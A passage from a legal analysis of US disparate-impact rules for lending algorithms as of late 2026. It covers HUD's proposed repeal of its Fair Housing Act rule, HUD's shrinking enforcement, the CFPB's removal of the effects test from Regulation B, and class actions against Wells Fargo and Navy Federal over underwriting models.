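A repeal would also reopen some questions that HUD settled in 2013. Many courts have adopted the three steps in their own precedents and would probably keep them. In other courts, lenders could try to revive an older test, such as the Seventh Circuit's four factors. HUD's administrative judges would lose the rule they now have to follow. Before 2013, they disagreed about which side had to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

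The wording of the third step could decide a case about a model, such as the earlier one in which the plaintiff's alternative led to eight more defaults. Under section 100.500, she has to show only that her model could serve the lender's interest. Without that section, she would have to argue for that standard. She might well win by citing Justice Kennedy's opinion, but the lender would cite *Wards Cove* and demand an equally effective alternative.

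She could also no longer rely on the words "predictably will cause". She could still argue from the statute that a model can be challenged before it has rejected anyone, but a judge would have to decide that point too.

Critics of the proposal mostly predicted less enforcement, which depends more on HUD's intentions than on the text of the regulation. Spencer Fane's *HUD Moves to Dismantle Its Disparate Impact Framework*, a law firm's analysis, connects the proposal with the lower priority HUD was giving to fair lending. HUD had already changed its priorities by memo while the 2013 test was in force, and it could have kept ignoring the test without repealing it. But a repeal is harder to reverse than a memo, which a later administration can withdraw in a day. HUD took more than two years to restore the 2013 test after the 2020 rule.

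### The arguments for and against repeal

The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Backs HUD's Rescinding Disparate Impact Liability Rule* (2026) argues for repeal on the ground that the rule is unfair to defendants. The Alliance objects that the rule lets the government punish people for decisions about their own property that affect one group more than another, even if they never intended to discriminate. It also argues that the Fair Housing Act never supported such a rule. Justice Thomas took much the same view of the statute in 2015, but the Supreme Court rejected it by one vote. Repealing the regulation would not end the liability the Alliance objects to, because that liability comes from the Act as the Court has interpreted it.

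HUD made a more substantial argument in August 2026, when it proposed to remove disparate impact from a second set of regulations. These implement Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. HUD wrote that an organization can't know whether it risks disparate-impact liability until it examines its results by race, and that the risk then pushes it to change those results by treating racial groups differently. HUD cited *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions.

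This argument bears directly on lenders that compare several models by race and pick the one with the smallest gap. Kennedy had the same worry about quotas, but he responded by limiting disparate-impact claims while still allowing them. If courts found the whole theory unconstitutional, which HUD has not asked them to do, they would have to strike down part of what the Fair Housing Act covers, and deleting a HUD regulation would make no difference.

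HUD's legal position is also much stronger on Title VI than on the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court said in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, but in 2015 it ruled that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *174 National, State, and Local Organizations Demand HUD Preserves Key Rule* (2026) announced a joint comment warning that repeal would significantly weaken one of the main tools against housing and lending discrimination. The Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Comment on NPRM Rescinding HUD Disparate Impact Rule* (2026) also opposed the repeal. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* notes that the proposal goes further than any earlier revision because it would remove the regulations entirely.

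These critics have a stronger argument about HUD's role than about the courts. After a repeal, a private plaintiff with good lawyers and a clear disparity would have less certainty but could still bring her claim. People who rely on HUD to investigate would lose more, because HUD investigators can find out which algorithm a lender used but are less likely to ask if their department thinks the matter is outside its responsibility.

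### The rule's status in December 2026

Section 100.500 was very probably still in force at the start of December 2026. In its August 10 notice, HUD described the repeal as only proposed, and no final rule had appeared by late November.

The August notice may have caused some of the delay. It supplements the January proposal and is in the same docket, so HUD may intend to finish the two together. HUD accepted comments until October 9 but said it would consider only those about Title VI. As Renee Williams points out, the notice proposed no further changes to the Fair Housing Act regulations.

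The Title VI part would do little for mortgage lenders because the statute's instructions to agencies exclude assistance in the form of "a contract of insurance or guaranty", and the Federal Housing Administration helps lenders by insuring their loans. It would mainly affect public housing agencies and others that receive HUD grants.

The rule also faces a lawsuit from an insurance trade association, which challenged the 2023 version in federal court in Washington. The judge ruled for HUD in September 2023, and the association appealed to the D.C. Circuit. In December 2025, HUD told the appeals court that it "intends to reconsider the 2023 Rule", which made it a reluctant defender of the rule. A final repeal would probably end the appeal. If the court found the rule unlawful first, a repeal would be largely unnecessary.

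Opponents could sue over a final repeal, as they did over the 2020 rule. Judge Mastroianni was troubled by provisions in that rule that no court had adopted. HUD has avoided that problem with the repeal because it adds no provisions. HUD would still have to explain why it now thinks the regulation does not provide clarity, three years after finding that it did.

While the regulation remains in force, HUD is free to enforce it, but has chosen to spend its resources on other cases.

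### Staff, charges and settlements

Most figures on HUD's enforcement come from its current and former employees. A September 2025 New York Times investigation, reposted by Portside, drew on internal documents and interviews. The Nonprofit Quarterly's *Trump Administration Defunds Fair Housing Police, Fires Two Whistleblowers* summarizes a whistleblower report that HUD lawyers sent to Congress. The lawyers later wrote in an article for the civil rights group PRRAC that HUD had fired them for alerting Congress. In November 2026, Politico obtained an internal report for the fiscal year that ended in September. Raw Story's *Leaked audio exposes denial of 'shocking' collapse by Trump's new DOJ enforcer* (2026) relays its contents.

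| Measure | Earlier level | Trump's second term | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair housing lawyers | 22 | 6 | Nonprofit Quarterly |
| Charges of discrimination | About 35 a year | 4, from January to about September 2025 | Portside |
| Money from settlements | $4 million to $8 million a year | Under $200,000, January to July 2025 | Portside |
| Complaints prepared for court | About 32 a year | 13, in the year to September 2026 | Raw Story |
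| Complaints settled | More than 600 a year | 62, in the year to September 2026 | Raw Story |

A senior official gave a higher estimate for the last row, about 100 settlements, which would still be a drop of more than 80%. The settlement money fell further, to $200,000. Even at the low end of the earlier range, seven months would have brought in about $2.3 million, more than ten times as much.

Most of the decline in settlements must have been in cases about other kinds of discrimination, because dropping disparate-impact cases cannot explain declines this large. The earlier averages for cases and settlements include Trump's first term, when HUD, by its own later account, also refused to pursue disparate-impact cases.

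Staffing explains some of the decline. According to GlobeSt's *HUD Appointees Accused of Slowing Investigations Into Housing Discrimination* (2025), 22 lawyers used to handle about 2,000 complaints a year, or roughly 90 each. With the same caseload, six lawyers would have more than 330 each. A case about an underwriting model needs statisticians, months of argument over records and at least one lawyer who understands the model. An office with that workload would have trouble bringing such a case even if its leaders wanted to.

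HUD's leaders also took away career officials' power to approve settlements or issue charges, according to Jacy Gaige, a former director of enforcement at HUD. "With one email, the entire process was shut down," Gaige said. NLIHC, the low-income housing coalition, wrote in a summary of the whistleblower report that HUD closed or halted at least 115 cases by intercepting referrals to the Justice Department and withdrawing charges. Ten HUD officials told ProPublica that the department was withholding charges it should already have issued.

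One withdrawn case resembles a dispute over an algorithm because Texas had scored applications to distribute flood-protection money after Hurricane Harvey. Houston residents complained that the scoring criteria worked against Black and Hispanic neighborhoods. ProPublica reported that HUD referred the case to the Justice Department on January 15, 2025, and withdrew the referral on February 13 without a public explanation.

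The Real Deal's *Trump Appointees Hamstring HUD's Fair Housing Enforcement* (2025) reports that HUD also shelved lending cases about redlining and biased home appraisals, although nobody has published a count. These cases are the most similar to a challenge to an underwriting model, since they also depend on comparing results across neighborhoods or groups.

### HUD's defense of its record

HUD denies that it has cut back enforcement. Spokeswoman Kasey Lovett called the accusation "patently false" and said that HUD had handled more than 4,100 cases since Trump returned to office, about as many as in earlier years. Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Accused of Gutting Fair Housing Act Enforcement* (2025) notes that she did not say how many of them HUD had investigated or taken to court. Craig Trainor, the head of HUD's fair housing office, told staff in October 2026 that they were "doing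 more and doing it better."

In June 2026, HUD announced 15 recent enforcement actions and said it had cut the backlog inherited from the Biden administration by 27%. Trainor said investigators under Biden had "chased nonexistent discrimination emanating from statistical disparities" while real victims waited. A 2024 finding by HUD's inspector general that about 70% of cases missed the Fair Housing Act's 100-day deadline supports HUD's point about delays. A tenant being harassed by her landlord also needs help more urgently than a borrower waiting for an audit of a credit model.

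Every disparate-impact case against a model must begin with a statistical disparity. An official who does not consider such disparities evidence of anything will not open a case, even if section 100.500 allows it.

HUD's *Recent Charges, Settlements, and Enforcement Actions* lists 15 actions, of which seven are charges or later court settlements and eight are settlements without a charge. None involved a lender. They concern sexual harassment, families with children, disability and domestic violence, nearly all in rental housing. The action closest to disparate impact is a $2,500 settlement with a landlord accused of refusing to rent a two-bedroom apartment to a family of five, a dispute similar to the 1993 mobile home park case.

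The absence of lenders from one list is weak evidence by itself, because most fair housing complaints are about rentals. If one case in 20 involved lending, a random selection of 15 cases would include no lending cases about 46% of the time. The absence is stronger evidence when combined with the shelved redlining cases and Trainor's statement.

The 27% figure is hard to interpret because a backlog can shrink when investigators resolve complaints, when they dismiss them, or when fewer people file them. In October 2026, Representative Ritchie Torres asked HUD whether it had dismissed cases without full investigations, according to *Gay congressman presses HUD Secretary Scott Turner over agency's retreat* (The Advocate, 2026).

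The leaked figures suggest that most of the 27% reduction in the backlog did not come from charges and settlements. Even by the higher estimate of settlements, HUD settled or prepared for court about 113 complaints in the year to September 2026. Those complaints would make up 27% of the backlog only if it had held about 420 cases, and HUD receives thousands of complaints a year. This check is rough because the periods do not match exactly. The remaining cases could have ended in findings of no cause, which may have been correct, or in withdrawals by people who had given up.

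HUD could settle the matter by releasing its data, but the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) states that HUD and the Justice Department refused to share complaint data for the first time since the annual series began in 1996. HUD also withheld the data from state and local agencies that it funds. The Alliance's *2025 NFHA Fair Housing Trends Report* (2025) had included HUD's figures for 2024 and a breakdown by type of transaction, so outsiders could see the number of lending complaints.

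Without HUD's figures, the Alliance could count only the 20,805 complaints that private groups and the Justice Department handled in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. The share based on race fell. The Alliance warns against reading this as a decline in discrimination, because funding cuts had forced some private groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services. In August 2026 a federal judge found that HUD had failed to justify its overhaul of a fair housing grant program (Claire Williams, *Judge blocks HUD overhaul of fair housing grants*, 2026). Separately, 16 states and the District of Columbia agreed to drop a suit over HUD's funding of state enforcement, which Massachusetts called a full victory (Law360, *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes*).

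In a May 2026 letter, Democratic senators led by Lisa Blunt Rochester accused HUD of refusing to investigate discrimination cases (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, *Senator Blunt Rochester leads 13 Democratic Senators in Opposing HUD's Failure*, 2026). Under the Fair Housing Act, HUD "shall" investigate complaints and "shall" issue a charge when it finds reasonable cause. An agency with few lawyers has to set priorities, and courts rarely second-guess them, so HUD can decide not to look for disparate-impact cases on its own. It has less freedom to ignore a case that an applicant brings to it, especially while its own regulation sets out how to judge such a case.

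HUD is unlikely to issue a charge if an applicant files a disparate-impact complaint in late 2026. The time she spends waiting for HUD does not count against her deadline to sue, but a long wait can still hurt her case because the lender may replace its model in the meantime.

The Justice Department may not step in either. It can sue without waiting for HUD, but in December 2025 it removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. In November 2026, Trump chose Trainor to lead the department's civil rights division.

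### Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's software

The Federal Housing Finance Agency had been the regulator best placed to examine mortgage algorithms without waiting for a complaint. In February 2026 it repealed its 2024 fair-lending rule for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

After the repeal, the companies' software is still subject to the Fair Housing Act, and anyone who had a right to sue still has it. The agency can still examine Desktop Underwriter and Loan Product Advisor as the companies' regulator, but no fair-lending regulation of its own now requires it to. The companies no longer have to prepare three-year plans for reducing barriers to mortgages.

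The 1992 statute that governs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also requires HUD to periodically review and comment on whether their underwriting guidelines are consistent with the Fair Housing Act. Neither the executive order nor the repeal of section 100.500 can remove that duty, but the statute lets HUD decide when to conduct the reviews. Because HUD has rejected the use of statistical disparities, it would presumably check the guidelines for explicit discrimination and find none, since the underwriting software doesn't use race as an input.

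The timing is unfortunate because lenders are starting to use new credit scores, which can widen or narrow the 8.5-point gap between Black and white applicants that Bhutta and colleagues found in the software's recommendations. The companies can measure the effect by running old applications through the software with both the old and new scores, and their regulator can ask for the results.

Outsiders will have to wait for HMDA data on the loans. The public data could show a change in lenders' denials but not whether the software caused it. Federal Reserve economists have the confidential data and could repeat their study. A private plaintiff would have to sue Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac and survive a motion to dismiss before she could demand the same information. She might also have sued under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the CFPB's 2026 rule removed disparate impact from that statute's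 regulation.

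## The 2026 credit rule and the reversed position of mortgages

Regulation B began recognizing disparate impact in 1977, when the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulation, added a footnote about an "effects test" for creditworthiness. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove the test and gave the public 30 days to comment. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged. The CFPB published the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on April 22, and it took effect on July 21.

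The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. Under the new official commentary, a neutral practice is illegal only if its criteria "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and the lender designed or applied them intending to help or hurt a protected group. The CFPB also deleted a warning that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged under the effects test. In two other changes, it narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programs aimed at underserved groups.

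Suppose the lender in the earlier two-model example also makes car loans, and its car-loan model approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. A rejected mortgage applicant can use a gap like that to begin a disparate-impact case under the Fair Housing Act. But in a court that accepts the CFPB's reading of ECOA, a rejected car buyer's disparate-impact claim would fail, even if the lender already had an equally accurate model with half the gap.

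She could still win by proving that the lender picked ZIP codes as an input in order to keep out Black borrowers. But knowing about a disparity is not usually the same as intending it, and a developer who let software weigh 25 ordinary inputs may never have thought about race.

### The dispute over ECOA's wording

ECOA forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that these words cover only intentional discrimination, because the Supreme Court has looked for phrases about results before allowing disparate-impact claims, and ECOA has none. Such phrases appear in federal employment law, which forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and in the Fair Housing Act's section on sales and rentals, which forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a case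 about age discrimination at work, a plurality of the justices allowed disparate-impact claims under a section that had such a phrase and noted that a neighboring section without one did not allow them.

The Fair Housing Act's lending section is an obvious problem for the CFPB's argument that ECOA doesn't allow disparate-impact claims because it has no language about discriminatory effects. That section is worded much like ECOA and has no such language either, yet the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims covers it.

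The CFPB answers that the Court explained this part of its decision only briefly and relied on surrounding provisions that ECOA lacks. One is the lending section's exemption for appraisers, which presupposes disparate-impact claims. The Court also cited *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979), which concerned a school funding law. Half of the relevant sentence in that law referred to effects, and the justices read the other half the same way. ECOA's exemptions instead permit conduct that might otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes or considering age in a statistically sound scoring system.

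That distinction is reasonable, but a judge could also conclude that Congress probably meant the same thing in both statutes, because it used similar words about a similar business only six years apart.

Opponents also pointed to ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which tells courts to consider how far the lender's failure to comply "was intentional". They argued that this implies some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that the phrase might distinguish degrees of intent, such as purposeful and knowing. A simpler reply would have been that a lender can violate ECOA by accident without discriminating, for instance by forgetting to send a rejected applicant the reasons, so the provision makes sense whether or not ECOA covers disparate impact.

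Another commenter noted that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race but uses "because" for applicants who receive public assistance, and argued that Congress must have meant "on the basis of" to be broader. The CFPB attributed the difference to grammar, and it is probably right, since "on the basis of" would fit awkwardly into the clause about public assistance.

### What Congress and the courts thought

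The opponents' best evidence is ECOA's legislative history. In 1976, when Congress added race to ECOA, a Senate committee reported that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and told them to use *Griggs* as a guide. A House report supports the same reading.

The CFPB accepts that the committee reports support reading the ban to cover effects, but it gives them little weight because the text comes first. A commenter who supports the CFPB added that the ban on discrimination dates from 1974, two years before the Senate report. That argument is weak because Congress reenacted the whole of ECOA in 1976, as the CFPB itself recounts. The 1976 Congress, which first banned racial discrimination in all kinds of credit, had a committee report explaining that the ban covered effects. That comes close to settling the matter for a judge who consults legislative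 history, but the current Supreme Court relies on such history much less than the Court of the 1970s did.

Few appeals courts have considered the question:

- The Ninth Circuit accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA in *Miller v. American Express* (1982), after the company canceled a widow's credit card.
- The Fifth Circuit agreed in 1987, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision on other grounds.
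- The Sixth and D.C. Circuits assumed that ECOA allows the claims without deciding, and the D.C. Circuit remarked on the absence of language about effects.

The CFPB objects that none of these courts analyzed the statute's wording closely. It adds that appeals courts had reached a much clearer consensus on the Fair Housing Act by the time Congress amended that law in 1988. The comparison is fair, and it is one reason disparate-impact claims are more secure for housing. Opponents answered that the courts had never departed from the view that ECOA allows these claims.

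The CFPB also raised the concern about racial balancing that Justice Kennedy discussed in 2015, and wrote that its reading of ECOA avoids the constitutional problem. Some opponents replied that credit is unlike college admission, because approving one borrower does not require rejecting another. That is true when a lender has enough money to lend to both, but less true in the earlier example of two models, where the number of loans was fixed.

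### A reassurance that works only for home loans

The CFPB expects lenders to save money on testing and auditing their models for disparate impact and on "evaluating alternative lending strategies", that is, searching for less discriminatory models. It also expects them to experiment more freely with automated underwriting. Regulation B covers about 12,000 banks and credit unions and 482,000 other businesses, but the CFPB had no data to estimate their total savings.

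It conceded that some consumers might be denied credit or pay more, and would have fewer ways to seek redress. But it thought these harms "may be severely limited" because lenders are still liable under other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act and state laws similar to ECOA.

The CFPB's reassurance is legally correct for mortgages, although the agency gave it three months after HUD proposed to delete its own disparate-impact rule. The Fair Housing Act does not apply to car loans or credit cards. A consumer group told the CFPB that the rule would affect lending products differently. Credit card and student lenders, for example, automate most of their decisions, while many car loans involve dealing with someone in person. The CFPB answered that it had considered the consumer market as a whole and that differences between products did not change its analysis.

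The Fair Housing Act limits the harm that the 2026 credit rule can do to home borrowers. It also limits how much mortgage lenders can save under the rule, because a careful mortgage lender still has reason to test its models. Most of both the savings and the harm will therefore come in other kinds of lending, where only state law still provides undisputed disparate-impact claims.

### Two lawsuits

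The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026, together with the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test models for bias. The two companies expect the rule to reduce demand for their services, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. BLDS had joined the Alliance's suit against HUD's 2020 rule for much the same reason.

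The plaintiffs argue that the rule is contrary to ECOA, that the CFPB exceeded its authority and that it did not follow required procedures. "The statute did not change. The legal decisions did not change," said Lisa Rice, who leads the National Fair Housing Alliance. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also claim the appointment of the CFPB's acting director was invalid, and that this alone makes the rule invalid. If the judge agreed, she could strike down the rule without deciding what ECOA means.

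These plaintiffs, unlike the groups that stopped HUD's 2020 rule, did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the amended Regulation B took effect on schedule. Judge Beryl Howell has given both sides until January 12, 2027 to finish their written arguments, so a decision before then is unlikely. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts that the loser will appeal and that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court, which it says "may well rule" that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims.

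The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts, challenging all three of the CFPB's changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them along with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The same court blocked HUD's rule in 2020, although a different judge may view the CFPB's rule differently. The CFPB has a more developed argument from the statute's text than HUD had for its prediction defense.

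The two courts could disagree, and appeals from them would go to different appeals courts. The D.C. Circuit has assumed an answer without deciding the question, and the CFPB discusses no rulings from the First Circuit, which hears appeals from Massachusetts.

### Why the rule does not bind the courts

After *Loper Bright*, judges do not have to accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, and the CFPB acknowledges that courts are "the ultimate arbiters" of whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. A rejected credit card applicant can still file such a claim. In California and the eight other Ninth Circuit states, she can cite *Miller* as precedent, and the lender would have to argue that later Supreme Court decisions have superseded it. Whether ECOA allows these claims is an open question in most of the country.

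The rule will still help lenders in these cases because their lawyers can now argue against disparate-impact claims by quoting Regulation B, which applicants' lawyers could quote in support of such claims before July 2026.

ECOA also protects a lender that acts in good faith in conformity with a CFPB rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A lender sued over a model it used in late 2026 would almost certainly raise this defense. The applicant could answer that the rule didn't require the lender to use that model, so the lender wasn't acting in conformity with the rule by using it. If the lender's argument succeeded, a later victory for the groups now suing the CFPB would do little for people whose applications lenders rejected in the meantime.

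A Supreme Court decision on ECOA could also affect mortgages. To reject disparate impact under ECOA, the justices would have to deal with their 2015 holding on the Fair Housing Act's similarly worded lending section. They could distinguish it, as the CFPB does, or cast doubt on it. Three of the five justices in the 2015 majority have left the Court. But the Court seldom overturns its own reading of a statute, because Congress can correct a mistake by amending the law. Fair Housing Act claims against mortgage lenders are therefore much safer than claims under ECOA, though not completely safe.

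### What bank examiners look for

Few lenders are ever sued over a model, but regulators examine banks regularly. Interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* suggested that lenders test their models mainly because of these examinations, so a change in examinations can matter more than a change in the law.

Bank supervisors acted before the CFPB finished its rule. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency removed disparate impact from its fair-lending handbook and told examiners to stop looking for it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which examines many state banks, revised its manual in August to focus on disparate treatment. The National Credit Union Administration made a similar change later that year. Cooley describes the CFPB's rule as one of this series of moves to curb fair-lending supervision. The CFPB will also stop using disparate impact under ECOA, according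 to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

Congress left the Federal Reserve the power to write ECOA rules for many car dealers, so the CFPB's amendment does not cover them. Unless the Federal Reserve makes the same change to its own version of Regulation B, a dealer that arranges a loan and the finance company that funds it could be subject to conflicting regulations. Some commenters asked the two agencies to coordinate.

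The changes to examinations affect mortgages as much as other loans. A bank is still liable under the Fair Housing Act for a practice its examiner never asks about, but someone else now has to discover it. ECOA requires bank supervisors to refer a lender to the Justice Department when they believe it has a pattern of discriminatory denials, but examiners who do not test for disparate impact will find no disparate-impact cases to refer.

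### Eight kinds of loan compared

The table shows federal law as of December 2026. "Settled" means the Supreme Court has held that the statute allows disparate-impact claims.

| Loan | Does the Fair Housing Act apply? | Is a federal disparate-impact claim available? | Who could bring it? | Is a federal agency looking for it? | Data on race and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase mortgage | Yes | Settled under the Fair Housing Act, disputed under ECOA | Anyone harmed, HUD, Justice Department | Low priority at HUD | Lender must ask; many report to HMDA |
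| Refinancing | Yes | Settled under the Fair Housing Act, disputed under ECOA | Anyone harmed, HUD, Justice Department | Low priority at HUD | Lender must ask if it is the main home; many report to HMDA |
| Home-equity loan | Yes | Settled under the Fair Housing Act, disputed under ECOA | Anyone harmed, HUD, Justice Department | Low priority at HUD | HMDA, if the lender makes enough of them |
| Home-improvement loan | Yes, even if unsecured | Settled under the Fair Housing Act, disputed under ECOA | Anyone harmed, HUD, Justice Department | Low priority at HUD | HMDA if the home secures it, otherwise estimates |
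| Car loan | No | Disputed, ECOA only | Mainly applicants | Not the CFPB | Estimates from names and addresses |
| Credit card | No | Disputed, ECOA only | Mainly applicants | Not the CFPB | Estimates from names and addresses |
| Private student loan | No | Disputed, ECOA only | Mainly applicants | Not the CFPB | Estimates from names and addresses |
| Small-business loan | Only if a home secures it or the money is for housing | Usually disputed, ECOA only | Mainly applicants | Not the CFPB | New collection, with compliance due in 2028 |

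Disparate-impact theory now has its strongest federal legal support in home lending, the category that Kumar and colleagues set aside in 2022. They wrote mainly about ECOA, whose regulation supported the theory at the time but now rejects it.

Whether the Fair Housing Act covers a loan can depend on details unrelated to the lender's model. Suppose a lender's software quotes a baker a high rate on a $50,000 loan for a new oven. She has only the disputed claim under ECOA if the loan is unsecured, but if she offers her house as collateral, the Fair Housing Act applies and her claim rests on settled law, even though the software may use the same formula in both cases.

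The rule also hurts home borrowers, because they have two years to sue under the Fair Housing Act but five under ECOA. If a homeowner learns from a news report, three years after her lender's model rejected her, that it rejected Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones, she is too late for an ordinary claim under the Fair Housing Act. She would have to sue under ECOA and persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread that law.

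The right to sue over home loans remains, but the government has little interest in using it. Although HUD could investigate the first four loans in the table, it has chosen other priorities, which leaves applicants and fair housing groups to investigate and sue.

### The data behind the claims

The CFPB's April rule kept the requirement that lenders ask for the race and sex of people applying to buy or refinance their main home. It also kept the general ban on asking other applicants, so a car buyer would have to rely on a disputed legal theory without a record of other applicants' race to test it.

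Some car and credit card lenders estimate their applicants' race to check their own lending for racial disparities. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could continue doing this, partly because other laws still impose disparate-impact liability. The CFPB declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that the agency had no authority over the other laws. The new rule doesn't forbid these estimates, but a cautious lender might stop making them because the CFPB also wrote that analyzing results by race can push lenders toward unconstitutional racial balancing.

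Data on small-business loans should improve, though less than the CFPB once planned. In 2010 Congress required lenders to collect information about applicants, including whether women or minorities own the business. A new version of the CFPB's rule on this collection took effect on June 30, 2026, and lenders must comply from January 1, 2028. According to KPMG (2026), it covers less than the 2023 version because the CFPB wanted to start with "core lending products, lenders, small businesses and data points". If lenders report on time, researchers will have records on a kind of credit that they have mostly had to study through surveys and estimates. Meanwhile, the legal theory that would make a disparity grounds for a legal claim has become uncertain.

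Mortgage data have a firmer legal basis. Congress requires lenders to report the race and sex of mortgage applicants under HMDA, so the CFPB cannot abolish that requirement by regulation. But it can raise the number of loans a lender must make before it has to report, which would remove small lenders from the records.

The CFPB could also stop requiring lenders to report the underwriting software's recommendation. It added that field at its own discretion in a 2015 rule, and in 2019 it asked the public whether to drop some of the fields it had added this way. Bhutta and colleagues needed the field to separate the software's part in the racial gap from the lenders' part. Without it, an analyst could still count how many Black and white applicants each lender rejected, but could not tell from HMDA data whether the software had recommended approving them.

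## Lawsuits and state action against lending models, 2022 to 2026

Two class actions against large mortgage lenders show how far applicants can get without HUD. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which spreads the cost across the group. This matters in a case about a model because the statistical work costs about as much for one applicant as for 100,000. If the experts charged $500,000 (an invented figure), the cost would be about $4 each for a class of 119,100 people, the plaintiffs' minimum estimate in the case against Wells Fargo. For eight people suing on their own, the cost would be $62,500 each.

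### Wells Fargo's 14,000 rules

In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Wells Fargo had approved 47% of Black borrowers' refinancing applications in 2020, compared with 71% at other lenders combined. By June 2022 applicants had filed six suits against the bank in federal court in California, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*. Judge James Donato combined them in January 2023. The bank answered the complaint, so the case proceeded to discovery without a ruling on dismissal.

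The plaintiffs accused the bank of "digital redlining". They said it ran applications through a central system called CORE, whose "race-infected lending algorithms" worked with little or no human supervision. The evidence was less simple. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* (2025) describes several connected tools:

- CORE guides staff through an application and displays information. It makes no lending decisions.
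- The Risk Engine applies the bank's policies, such as a minimum credit score of 700 for certain loans, and assigns applicants to credit risk classes. Its largest component has 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes.
- The Enhanced Credit Score (ECS) comes from two scorecards, each of which fits on two or three sheets of paper. A person could calculate the score by hand.

A human underwriter then made the final decision, which the plaintiffs did not dispute.

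The plaintiffs' expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, compared approval rates while controlling for key underwriting factors and found statistically significant gaps that favored white applicants. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, largely accepted the calculation and testified that "you will almost always find an underwriting disparity, on average, for minorities". But she said nobody could tell why the bank had denied minority applicants without reading at least a sample of their files.

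In August 2025 Judge Donato refused to let the case proceed as a class action. To meet the commonality requirement, class members must share a question whose answer would settle a central issue for all of them. The judge relied on *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court did not let women sue as a class over millions of pay and promotion decisions that Walmart had left to local managers. He found no "glue" connecting the mortgage denials, and no classwide evidence that the bank's system had caused the gap.

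The plaintiffs' statistics did not fit their claim very well. Kurzendoerfer's controls probably captured much of what the scorecards measure, and a gap that remains after those controls is hard to attribute to the scorecards. Such a gap is better evidence of disparate treatment, but the plaintiffs had relied almost entirely on disparate impact.

The choice of class caused a similar difficulty. For purchase loans and refinancing, the plaintiffs wanted to represent minority applicants whom the bank had denied after ECS or an outside system, such as Fannie Mae's, approved them. Although this is a sensible way to find creditworthy people, if ECS approved an applicant, something else must have caused the denial, perhaps another rule or the underwriter.

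The plaintiffs' most promising lead was their claim that Wells Fargo itself had found three potential proxies for race in its ECS model: serious negative items on a credit report, the average age of the applicant's accounts, and recent credit inquiries. The judge replied that the plaintiffs, not the bank, had to prove causation. The scorecards were simple enough that an expert could presumably have recalculated the scores without those inputs and counted how many applicants moved to a better risk class, but the order mentions no such test.

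The judge also thought the 14,000 rules made it less likely that applicants had a common complaint. This reasoning is less convincing, because thousands of rules can form one policy if the same software applies them to everyone. HUD said in 2013 that a plaintiff may sometimes challenge a whole decision process when its parts cannot be separated. Even so, the plaintiffs would have had to show that the software, rather than the underwriters' judgment, produced the gap.

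The order also shows that HUD's wording can matter little in court. Both sides accepted a version of the three-step test from a 2021 Ninth Circuit decision, which requires the plaintiff's alternative to be "equally effective". HUD rejected that requirement in 2013 and again in 2023. In the earlier example of two models, the alternative with eight more defaults could therefore fail this test in California even though it might satisfy HUD's regulation.

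Judge Donato left the named plaintiffs to pursue their claims individually and had not yet decided the bank's motion for summary judgment. Law360's list of its coverage, *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*, shows no later ruling.

The bank's shareholders had more success. In May 2026 a judge approved a $110 million settlement of their suit over discriminatory hiring and lending (Bloomberg Government, *Wells Fargo's $110 Million Discrimination Settlement is Approved*, 2026). The settlement includes a $100 million mortgage assistance fund for low- and moderate-income borrowers, though not specifically for people the bank rejected.

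### Navy Federal's secret algorithm

Navy Federal, the largest U.S. credit union, serves members of the military and their families. In December 2023 CNN reported that the credit union had approved more than 75% of white applicants, nearly 70% of Asian applicants and less than 50% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages in 2022. The Black approval rate was less than 67% of the white rate, well short of four-fifths.

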